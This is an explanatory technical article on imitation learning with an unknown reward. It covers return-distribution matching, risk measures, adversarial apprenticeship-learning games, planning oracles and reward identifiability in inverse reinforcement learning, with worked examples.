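# Imitating an expert whose reward is unknown: oracles, reward identifiability and the number of demonstrations needed

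## Demonstrations, returns and risk

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. It is most closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Reinforcement learning requires someone to specify the reward first, which is the hard part for many tasks. Very few of the people who can drive well could write a formula for good driving, for example, but an imitation learning program can learn from records of them driving. Researchers have used imitation learning in robotics, autonomous vehicles, finance and language models.

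Theorists assume that the expert earns rewards under some reward function, and they judge the learner by the same function, which the learner usually never sees. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the expert's behaviour. Another approach is to leave the reward unknown and copy the expert closely enough that the learner does as well under any reward that might be the true one. Most of the literature takes "as well" to mean the same average reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, use a stricter definition, which requires the same spread of good and bad outcomes.

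### The setting

The environment is a finite Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps, and every run begins in the same known state s₀. When the expert or the learner takes action a in state s at step h, the environment moves to state s′ with probability pₕ(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. The table of probabilities p is the transition model, which the learner knows in some versions of the problem but not in others. A reward function r assigns a number rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1 to every combination of state, action and step, so it is a table with SAH entries. Rewards are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the states.

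A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and step. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, policy may also depend on all earlier states and actions. It needs no separate record of past rewards, because the past states and actions determine them. With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps, a Markovian policy needs at most 100 entries, one for each state at each step. A history-dependent policy may have to cover (SA)^(H−1), or about 2 × 10¹⁵, different pasts at the last step alone.

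A demonstration is one recorded trajectory of the expert. It consists of H states and the H actions taken in them, without rewards. The learner receives N demonstrations from independent runs of the expert's policy πᴱ, which may be history-dependent. Given a reward function, a trajectory's return is the sum of its H rewards and lies between 0 and H. Because runs are random, a policy π under a reward r has a probability distribution over returns, called its return distribution η(π, r). The mean of this distribution is the expected return J(π, r).

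One more object matters for what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy is the list of probabilities dₕ(s, a) that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Expected return is a weighted sum of these entries:

J(π, r) = Σ dₕ(s, a) · rₕ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average return under every reward function, but their return distributions can differ. This is because the occupancy measure describes each step separately, while the return distribution also depends on which early and late rewards occur in the same run.

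### Two distances between distributions

Measuring how close a learner's return distribution is to the expert's requires a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For distributions on finitely many points, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities at each point.

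Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the outcomes lie. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe it as the least effort that turns one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. On the real line this has a simple form. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distribution functions (the probability of an outcome no larger than x), the distance is the area between their graphs:

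W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx.

Take two return distributions over four steps, each on the three points 0, 2 and 4.

| Return | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under μ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability under ν | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.6. For the Wasserstein distance, the cumulative probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4 between 0 and 2, and 0.9 and 0.6 between 2 and 4. They differ by 0.3 over a length of 4, so the area between them is 1.2. Moving probability directly gives the same number, because 0.3 moves from 2 down to 0 and another 0.3 moves from 2 up to 4, each over a distance of 2.

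If the probabilities stay the same but the three outcomes move closer together, to 1.99, 2 and 2.01, total variation is still 0.6, while Wasserstein distance drops to 0.006. Wasserstein distance seems the better measure here, because the two policies' returns never differ by more than 0.02. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes this sensitivity to the distance between outcomes by saying that Wasserstein distance measures "horizontal" discrepancies. In bad cases, total variation also requires a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon.

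### Equal averages, different risks

Both μ and ν have mean 2, so a learner that considers only expected return has no reason to prefer either. Most people would prefer one, because the variance is 0.8 under μ and 3.2 under ν, and ν yields nothing four times as often. The usual way to describe such preferences is with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible return. A risk-averse agent prefers μ because its utility function is concave, meaning each further unit of return adds less utility, while a risk-seeking agent has a convex utility function and prefers ν.

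Attitudes to risk can also shift during a task. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, imagine someone choosing between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros and to take the sure money if they have earned nothing. The state and the options are the same in both cases, and a Markovian policy cannot take into account the money already collected.

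A common summary of the bad end of a distribution is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the average of the worst share α of outcomes; Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, write of the "average of the 100p% worst losses". For returns, where low is bad, the formula averages the quantile function F⁻¹ over the lowest α of its range:

CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 0 to α.

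At level 0.4, the worst 40% of outcomes under μ consist of probability 0.1 at return 0 and 0.3 at return 2, so the CVaR is 1.5. Under ν, the worst 40% all have return 0, so the CVaR is 0. The formula counts only the part of μ's probability at 2 needed to reach 0.4. A cruder definition, the mean of all returns up to the 0.4 quantile, includes all the probability at 2 and would give 1.78 for μ. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that competing definitions can disagree when a distribution has jumps, as the return distribution of a finite decision process always does.

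Imitation researchers turned to CVaR after observing a failure in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its actions from the expert's. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) ran experts and GAIL imitators on simulated control tasks and scored the runs with the expert's own cost function. On tasks such as controlling a hopping robot and a humanoid, the imitators had a heavier tail of very high-cost runs than the experts. Their method adds a CVaR penalty to the training objective, which lowers tail risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk. This is safer but not quite imitation, because even a risk-seeking expert would be copied by a cautious policy. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), by Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, instead requires the learner to do at least as well as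 the expert on a risk measure, a goal that risk-neutral imitation cannot meet.

Lazzati and Metelli object that the mean and the CVaR at one chosen level capture only a narrow slice of a return distribution. The pair above bears them out. At level 0.1 the CVaR of μ is 0 and so is that of ν, and their means agree too, so a learner that checked those two numbers could not tell them apart. Matching the whole distribution in Wasserstein distance closes this gap. If the distance between the learner's and the expert's return distributions is at most ε, Lazzati and Metelli show that

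- the means differ by at most ε;
- the CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α;
- the variances differ by at most 4Hε.

The difference between two means is the signed area between the cumulative distribution functions, which cannot exceed the unsigned area, the Wasserstein distance. For CVaR, the Wasserstein distance also equals the average absolute gap between the two quantile functions. The lowest α of the distribution contributes at most the whole of this gap, and CVaR divides that contribution by α. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. On the interval from 0 to H, the square has slope at most 2H, so the mean squares differ by at most 2Hε. The squared means also differ by at most 2Hε, because the means differ by at most ε and add up to at most 2H.

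The middle bound allows a large gap in CVaR when α is small. Suppose H = 10, the expert always earns 10, and the learner earns 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and nothing in the other. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, but the CVaR at level 0.01 is 10 for the expert and 0 for the learner, a gap equal to the bound ε/α. A small Wasserstein error therefore doesn't rule out very rare disasters unless it is small compared with their probability.

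Wasserstein distance also doesn't show which of two distributions is better. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025), which tries to infer a random reward from behaviour, observes that matching two distributions does not express a preference for one over the other. A learner who beats the expert in every run counts as a mismatch, just like one who falls short.

### An expert that no Markovian policy can match

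The proof of Proposition 3.2 in Lazzati and Metelli uses a small example to show how much a Markovian imitator can differ from a history-dependent expert. The example has four states, two actions and three steps. In the start state s₀, every action gives a reward of 0 and leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability ½ each. Any action gives a reward of 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, and then leads to s₃. There, action a₁ gives a reward of 0 and action a₂ gives a reward of 1.

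The expert plays a₁ everywhere until s₃. There it plays a₁ if it came through s₁, and a₂ if it came through s₂. Only two trajectories can occur:

| Chance leads to | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₀, a₁: reward 0 | s₁, a₁: reward 1 | s₃, a₁: reward 0 | 1 |
| s₂ | s₀, a₁: reward 0 | s₂, a₁: reward 0 | s₃, a₂: reward 1 | 1 |

The expert always earns exactly 1, even turning down a second reward after a lucky start. This is consistent with wanting no variation in its return, but not with maximising the average.

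A Markovian policy must treat s₃ the same way whichever state came before. Let q be the probability that it plays a₁ there. Its choices at the first two steps do not affect the return, so q settles everything: the return is 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability ½, and 2 with probability (1 − q)/2. The expert's cumulative function jumps from 0 to 1 at the return 1. The Markovian policy's function stands at q/2 between 0 and 1, and at (1 + q)/2 between 1 and 2. The area between them is

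W = q/2 + (1 − (1 + q)/2) = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = ½.

The q cancels. Every Markovian policy, randomised or not, is at distance 0.5 from this expert, and more demonstrations would not help.

With q = ½ and a₁ in the earlier states, the policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert, because the expert also plays each action in s₃ half the time. The policy therefore matches the expert's average return under every reward function, but it returns 0 in a quarter of runs and 2 in another quarter. With q = 0, the policy always takes the last reward and earns 1 or 2, which is never less than the expert earns and is half a unit more on average. Its Wasserstein distance is also 0.5.

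Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give a similar, earlier construction in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, where a first action gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and is followed by a choice between rewards of 0 and 1. If the total reward may not vary, a Markovian policy has to avoid the random reward and gets a total of 0, while a policy that remembers the first reward can always bring the total to 1. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves more generally that, for mean-variance objectives over a fixed number of steps, a policy that keeps track of past rewards attains the optimum and Markovian policies alone are not enough. The expert in the four-state example likewise needs to remember only the running return, which is the reward collected so far.

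To use that memory, a learner must know what the rewards were. If we swap only the rewards in s₁ and s₂ in the four-state example, the expert's states and actions stay the same, but its return is now 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The same demonstrations could therefore come from an expert that avoids all variation in its return under the original rewards, or from one that doubles the effect of luck on its return under the swapped rewards. A learner that sees only states and actions can't tell which.

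## Matching the expert's average without its reward

A learner can match the expert's average return without knowing which reward is correct, because any policy with the expert's occupancy measure has the same average return as the expert under every reward table.

This suggests a goal that leaves out the true reward. For each policy π, find the reward under which π's average differs most from the expert's, and then choose the policy for which this largest gap is smallest:

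minimise over π the value of max over r of |J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r)|,

where r ranges over all reward tables with entries between 0 and 1. The true reward is one of these tables, so the gap under it can be no larger. Lazzati and Metelli credit two earlier works with the observation that this problem essentially comes down to matching occupancy measures. One is Abbeel and Ng (2004), *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the other is the 2016 paper by Ho and Ermon that introduced GAIL.

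### The worst reward for a given policy

Write dᴱ for the expert's occupancy measure and d for the learner's. The difference in average return is

J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r) = Σ (dᴱₕ(s, a) − dₕ(s, a)) · rₕ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

To make this as large as possible, set the reward to 1 wherever the expert's entry is larger than the learner's, and to 0 everywhere else. Only the positive differences remain in the sum. At each step both occupancy measures add up to 1, so the positive differences have the same total as the negative ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. That is the total variation distance. Adding up the steps gives

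max over r of |J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r)| = Σₕ TV(dᴱₕ, dₕ).

The absolute value makes no difference, because a reward of 1 wherever the learner's entry is larger gives a gap of the same size in the other direction.

Suppose that in the four-state example the learner always plays a₂ in s₃ and otherwise copies the expert. Their occupancy measures agree at the first two steps. At the third, the expert takes each action with probability ½, so the total variation distance between the measures is ½. For any reward table in the class, the learner's earnings differ from the expert's by at most half a unit. The learner earns half a unit more if only a₂ is rewarded at the third step, and half a unit less if only a₁ is.

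In *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek (2021) proves a version of this result for the long-run average reward per step. His bound has an extra factor of 2 in one direction, which the argument above shows is unnecessary. A smaller class of rewards corresponds to a weaker distance. For example, InfoGAIL, a variant of GAIL, minimises a Wasserstein distance between occupancy measures, which Ciosek notes bounds the gap only for rewards that change gradually between neighbouring states and actions.

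Markovian policies are enough for this goal even when the expert's policy depends on history, because every policy has a Markovian counterpart with the same occupancy measure. The counterpart plays action a in state s at step h with probability dₕ(s, a) / Σ_b dₕ(s, b), the share of visits to s at that step in which the original policy takes a.

The learner has only N demonstrations, so it must estimate the expert's averages. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) relates imitation under known transitions to estimating the expert's average return for all candidate rewards at once. Suppose an estimate Ĵ(r) is within ε of J(πᴱ, r) for every r, and the learner picks the policy whose largest gap from Ĵ is smallest. The expert's own policy has a largest gap of at most ε, so the chosen policy does too, and its average return is within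 2ε of the expert's under every reward. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the class of rewards. For the class of all tables, it must grow with S, according to a lower bound that Lazzati and Metelli cite from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

### A game between the learner and an adversary

Abbeel and Ng narrowed the class of rewards by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, which for driving might include speed and distance to the car ahead. A policy's average return is then the same weighted sum of the features' average totals. If the learner's average totals are close to the expert's, its average return is also close, for any bounded weights. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature for each of the SAH entries of the reward table, where the average totals are the occupancy measure.

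Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly looks for reward weights that separate the expert from every policy found so far, then finds a good policy for the resulting reward. These weights need not resemble the true ones. Their abstract says that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but that its policy will still perform close to the expert under that reward.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses a reward. The adversary is a part of the algorithm, and its job is to look for rewards under which the learner does worse than the expert. In general, round t of such a game goes like this:

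1. The adversary proposes a reward rₜ, based on how the earlier policies compared with the expert.
2. The learner calls a planning oracle, an assumed subroutine that returns the best policy for any one reward, and receives a policy πₜ for rₜ.
3. The learner adds πₜ to its collection, and the adversary compares πₜ with the expert.

After T rounds, the learner's final policy is a mixture. Before each run, the learner picks one of the T policies at random and follows it to the end. The mixture's occupancy measure is the average of the T policies' occupancy measures, and its average return under any reward is the average of their average returns.

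To see why the averaging matters, suppose the adversary can reward only the two actions in s₃. If it first rewards a₁, the oracle returns "always a₁". The expert beats this policy when a₂ is rewarded, so the adversary rewards a₂ next, and the oracle returns "always a₂". Each policy has a gap of ½, but an equal mixture of the two has no gap. If the adversary responded only to the latest policy, and the learner kept only that policy, they would alternate between a₁ and a₂ forever.

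The general guarantee has a short proof. Let the adversary use a no-regret method, meaning that its rewards, averaged over the rounds, separate the expert from the learner almost as well as the best single reward chosen in hindsight. Call the remaining difference ρ, which goes to zero as T grows. Then for every reward r in the class,

(1/T) Σₜ [J(πᴱ, r) − J(πₜ, r)] ≤ (1/T) Σₜ [J(πᴱ, rₜ) − J(πₜ, rₜ)] + ρ ≤ ρ.

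The final step holds because πₜ is the best policy for rₜ, so the expert cannot do better under rₜ. The left-hand side is how far the mixture falls short of the expert under r.

Syed and Schapire's adversary starts with an equal weight on each feature. In each round it scales the weights to add up to 1 and gives the planning oracle the weighted sum of the features as the reward. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the better the new policy did on that feature relative to the expert, so features on which the learner lags behind gain weight.

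Their setting has no last step, but it discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. If planning and the other approximations are exact, a shortfall of at most ε requires no more than about

T = 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds, with ε′ = ε/3.

With 100 features and ε = 0.3/(1 − γ), the bound is about 2,070 planning calls. It grows like ln k, where k is the number of features, while the corresponding bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows like k ln k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 therefore multiplies this bound by 3 and Abbeel and Ng's by 300.

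### Many rewards, one planning call

These methods depend on the fact that a weighted average of rewards is itself a reward. Expected return is linear in the reward, so

J(π, Σ wᵢ rᵢ) = Σ wᵢ J(π, rᵢ).

Suppose the adversary has proposed a thousand rewards and the learner wants the policy that does best on average across them. The learner can average the thousand reward tables entry by entry and call the planning oracle once, rather than solve a thousand planning problems.

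Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version of the game in which the learner plans in every round for the plain average of all the rewards so far, with a bonus for random behaviour that keeps its policy from changing abruptly. They attribute this version to Syed and Schapire, although in Syed and Schapire's published algorithm the adversary keeps the history, in its feature weights. Both versions need only one planning call per round. Averaging the rewards does not work for whole return distributions, because they are not linear in the reward.

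### Copying a bad expert

A learner that matches the expert under every reward also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire point out that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly".

They avoid this by assuming more about the reward. If the sign of each feature's weight is known, so that more of a feature is never worse, the learner can maximise its worst-case advantage over the expert instead of minimising the gap. This advantage is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the adversary chooses its weights first, and the learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. The advantage is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. Without an expert, the method returns the policy with the best average return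 under the worst admissible weights.

A learner cannot outperform the expert under every reward in the class when the class contains all rewards between 0 and 1. If r is in the class, so is 1 − r, and J(π, 1 − r) = H − J(π, r). A learner that beats the expert under r therefore does worse than the expert by the same amount under 1 − r.

Another problem arises when the learner can't do what the expert does. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Collecting stars is then the easiest way to tell the two apart, so the adversary rewards it. The learner may focus on stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the adversary has learned and stop collecting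 stars. The proof above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the oracle's policy does at least as well as the expert under each proposed reward.

### Solving the game directly

With known transitions and a small state space, the learner can skip the rounds. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turn the problem into a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and which standard software solves efficiently. In the finite-horizon setting, the unknowns are the entries of the learner's occupancy measure. They must be non-negative and satisfy

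Σₐ d₁(s₀, a) = 1,

Σₐ dₕ(s, a) = Σ dₕ₋₁(s′, a′) · pₕ₋₁(s | s′, a′) for every state s and step h ≥ 2, where the right-hand sum is over s′ and a′.

The second line requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. Every table that meets these conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy.

The objective is the sum over steps of the total variation distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's estimated one. The standard way to make this linear is to replace each absolute value with an unknown u that must be at least the learner's entry minus the expert's, and at least the negative of that difference. The program then minimises half the sum of the u's. With S = 10, A = 5 and H = 10, it has 500 occupancy entries and 500 u's. The formula for the Markovian counterpart turns the solution into a policy.

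In their experiments, Syed and colleagues solved the problem up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. Their program also produces a single policy instead of a mixture, and the same conversion works for any mixture from another method. Such a program acts as a minimax oracle for averages, a subroutine that returns the policy with the smallest worst-case mismatch with the demonstrations over all rewards. It runs in time polynomial in S, A and H, so there is no need to assume an oracle when matching averages.

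A table of occupancies is impractical for robots or video games, so Ho and Ermon's GAIL applies neural networks to the same game. A classifier replaces the adversary, and reinforcement learning replaces exact planning. Ciosek describes GAIL as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence D, which measures how well the best classifier could tell the two occupancy measures apart. He shows that their total variation distance is at most 2√D, so a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees a distance of at most 0.02. He also calls the training "very brittle", because both the classifier and the policy are hard to stabilise.

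### The price of a planning call

Planning takes little computation when the transitions are known and there are few states and actions. The learner works backwards from the last step, using the values already computed for the next step to find the best action in each state. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this takes about 5,000 multiplications. When the transitions are unknown and the state space is large, each call to the planning oracle is a full reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner has to explore the environment to find the reward.

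Swamy and colleagues object that this replaces the relatively easy problem of imitating an expert with a hard one that the learner must solve repeatedly. They prove that, in the worst case, the standard methods need on the order of Aᵀ interactions with the environment, where T is now the number of steps in a run, to achieve a return that falls short of the expert's by at most half the optimal value. With 5 actions and 10 steps, Aᵀ is about 9.8 million. This result applies to very large state spaces, since some reinforcement learning algorithms need only a number of interactions polynomial in S, A and H. It therefore seems to matter little for the tabular setting with known transitions, but a lot for robotics.

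Imitation isn't necessarily hard just because one method for it uses a hard subroutine. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* raises this doubt about reductions in general, and Swamy and colleagues show how to avoid the difficulty in this case. The demonstrations already show which states a good policy visits often, so the learner can start its practice runs in those states instead of searching for them.

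One of their algorithms builds the policy backwards from the last step. At step t, it places the learner in states from the demonstrations, tries random actions there, and follows the policies already chosen for later steps to the end. It then solves a small game between the learner and an adversary to choose the policy for step t alone. The number of interactions is polynomial in the number of steps.

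With this approach, a learner whose average training error is ε̄ can fall short of the expert by up to ε̄T² over T steps, whereas the standard methods have a bound that grows only linearly in T. For an error of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bounds are 10 and 0.1. The bound is worse because an early mistake can take the learner to states the expert never visits, where it has not practised.

The same T² appears in the bound for behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. Swamy and colleagues argue that practice runs still help. In their example, there are three parallel rows, the expert stays in the middle one, and the reward is given for being in either of the top two. Suppose the learner's policy mistakenly moves down at step 2 with probability 0.1 and goes straight afterwards. Behavioural cloning goes straight at step 1, as the expert does,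 and over 100 steps it loses 0.1 · 99 = 9.9 units of reward on average. An algorithm that tries out the later policies finds that moving up at step 1 loses no reward and makes the mistake at step 2 harmless.

The practical method mixes the two kinds of run, starting some from the expert's states and others from the beginning. In tests on five simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations for every method, it reached good policies with far fewer interactions than a strong adversarial baseline on four of the tasks. Starting half the runs from the expert's states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. The method requires a simulator that the learner can set to any state, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

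Their analysis also shows that the planning oracle is stronger than necessary. The proof for the game used only the fact that πₜ does at least as well as the expert under rₜ. Such a policy is often much easier to find than the best one.

### A single call for deterministic experts

Ciosek also does without the adversary. His method gives a reward of 1 to every state-action pair that occurs in the demonstrations and 0 to all others, then calls a reinforcement learning solver once. Wang and colleagues had proposed the same reward in 2019 without a guarantee.

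In Ciosek's proof, the expert rarely does anything missing from a large set of demonstrations, so it earns a reward close to 1 per step. The best policy earns at least as much. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a learner can earn the reward there only by taking that action too. A learner that earns close to 1 per step therefore agrees with the expert for long stretches, and its occupancy measure is close to the expert's.

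The guarantee holds for a finite environment without a last step, under three conditions. The expert must be deterministic. Under the expert's policy, every state must be reachable from every other, without a fixed cycle in the visits. The learner's policy must have the same property, which is awkward because nobody can check it before training. Ciosek then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance is at most η if the number of recorded steps is at least

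max{800 S, 450 ln(2/δ)} · τ³/η².

Here τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until a run's starting point no longer matters much. For S = 10, τ = 5, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 100 million steps. The bound is evidently loose, because on four simulated robots the method did well with 16 recorded episodes and stayed competitive with the alternatives with fewer. On the hopping robot, the method took 99 minutes, compared with 214 for GAIL. However, these robots have continuous states, so Ciosek had to use a smoothed version of the reward, to which the proof doesn't apply.

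Of the three conditions, only the deterministic expert is essential. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so a single planning call may not reproduce random behaviour. The four-state expert causes the same problem, even though its history determines its actions. Both of its actions in s₃ occur in the demonstrations and earn a reward of 1, so the solver may return "always a₁", with a gap of ½. The game avoids this by mixing policies from several calls.

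### Oracles that compute and oracles that inform

Researchers use "oracle" both for a subroutine that saves the learner computation and for a source of facts the learner doesn't have.

| Oracle | Learner provides | Learner receives | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning oracle | Transition model and one reward | Best policy for that reward | None |
| Minimax oracle | Transition model and demonstrations | Policy with the smallest worst mismatch | None |
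| Expert who answers queries about actions | A state | The expert's action there | About the expert's policy |
| Expert who answers queries about values | A state | The expert's expected remaining return | About the reward |

A learner with enough computing time could compute the answers of a planning or minimax oracle itself, so assuming such an oracle sets aside running time but cannot reduce the number of demonstrations the problem requires. An expert who answers queries can reduce that number. Ciosek mentions two algorithms, SMILe and DAgger, that collect more data from the expert during training, and notes that the expert is not always available for this.

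A reinforcement learning solver in an unknown environment does some of both, because it learns about the transitions while it computes a policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows how much the type of access to the environment can matter. It studies the spanning capacity of a class of policies, which measures how varied the class is. If the learner can draw samples from any state, spanning capacity characterises how many it needs in the worst case. If the learner can only run whole episodes from the start, a small spanning capacity no longer guarantees that a few samples are enough, and more computing power would not change that.

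In the four-state example, a minimax oracle receives the same input under the original and the swapped rewards, so it can't help the learner tell them apart. One query about values would distinguish them, because the expert's expected return from s₁ is 1 under the original rewards and 0 under the swapped ones.

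## What behaviour reveals about a reward

A learner that can't ask the expert about values could instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, then imitate the expert under that reward. To do this, it needs to assume how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert maximises its average return.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control decisions reveal the cost function behind them. They also credit Russell with pointing out in 1998 that the problem has no unique solution, even for a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement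 Learning* (2000) chooses, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out the constant reward, but the chosen reward need not be the true one.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which policy has the highest average reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers this ambiguity harmless because it leaves the order of the expert's preferences unchanged.

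Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns a number Φₕ(s), the potential, to each state at each step, and pays the agent for every rise in potential and charges it for every fall:

r′ₕ(s, a, s′) = rₕ(s, a) + Φₕ₊₁(s′) − Φₕ(s).

The new reward depends on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action. When we add up the rewards along a trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Similarly, if a hiker earns a euro for every metre climbed and pays one for every metre descended, the total depends only on the starting and final altitudes. If the potential is zero after the last step, every trajectory's return changes by −Φ₁(s₀). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

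*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adds another change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 2 in one case and 0 in the other, redistribution can change both rewards to 1.

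Skalse and colleagues then work out how much ambiguity each source of data leaves when the amount of data is unlimited. They treat a data source as a function of the reward. Two rewards that produce the same data are indistinguishable, and this matters only if they would lead to different results in the intended application. Some of their results, for discounted tasks without a last step, are:

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
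|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An expert that plays better actions more often, according to a known formula | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of every possible trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between pairs of trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards that no run can reach |

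Noise in the comparisons is useful because it reveals how much more a judge values one run than another, whereas a judge who never made mistakes would reveal only their order. In the comparison model, a judge who prefers one run to another 73% of the time values it about one unit more. Returns and noisy comparisons reveal redistribution of reward, which behaviour does not, and this is the important difference for return distributions.

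Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula for every reward that fits an expert of the kind in the second row. Their expert is entropy-regularised: it maximises its average return plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how random they are. Such an expert plays every action sometimes and better actions more often. In the H-step setting, the rewards that fit its policy π are

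rₕ(s, a) = λ ln πₕ(a | s) + vₕ(s) − Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) · vₕ₊₁(s′), summed over s′,

where v is the expert's value function, the best regularised return it can expect from each state onwards. The learner can choose any v that is zero after the last step, and each choice gives exactly one reward. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the reward table has 500 entries. The policy determines 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the five actions add up to 1, and the 100 values of v remain free.

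### What a second environment adds

The ambiguity arises because an expert's choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 can choose action a, which leads to state x, or action b, which leads to state y. If it chooses action a 73% of the time, then action a is worth about one unit more to it than action b, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. That difference could come from a higher immediate reward for action a or from state x being more valuable than state y.

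Observing the expert in a second environment can show how much of the unit comes from the action and how much from the destination. In this environment, action a leads to y and action b leads to x, and everything afterwards is the same. If the expert still chooses action a 73% of the time, the unit comes from the action. If it chooses action a 27% of the time, the unit comes from the destination. If it chooses both actions equally often, the action and the destination each contribute half a unit.

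Cao and colleagues prove that an expert's behaviour in two environments with the same reward generally determines that reward up to a constant, provided that the environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* explains what "enough" means in terms of shaping.

According to that paper (2022), the true reward cannot be identified if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same new reward.

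Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. The two experts' value functions are 2S unknown numbers. Each pair of a state and an action supplies one linear equation, because the formula for the reward must give the same answer in both environments. Let Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² be the tables of transition probabilities for action a, let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

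[ I − γ₁Tₐ¹ , I − γ₂Tₐ² ]

for all actions on top of each other. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2S − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

With 18 states, 5 actions and random transitions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 squares, changing either how often moves went wrong or just the discount factor was enough to achieve the required rank. But when the learner has to estimate the transitions, small errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also derive a safety margin.

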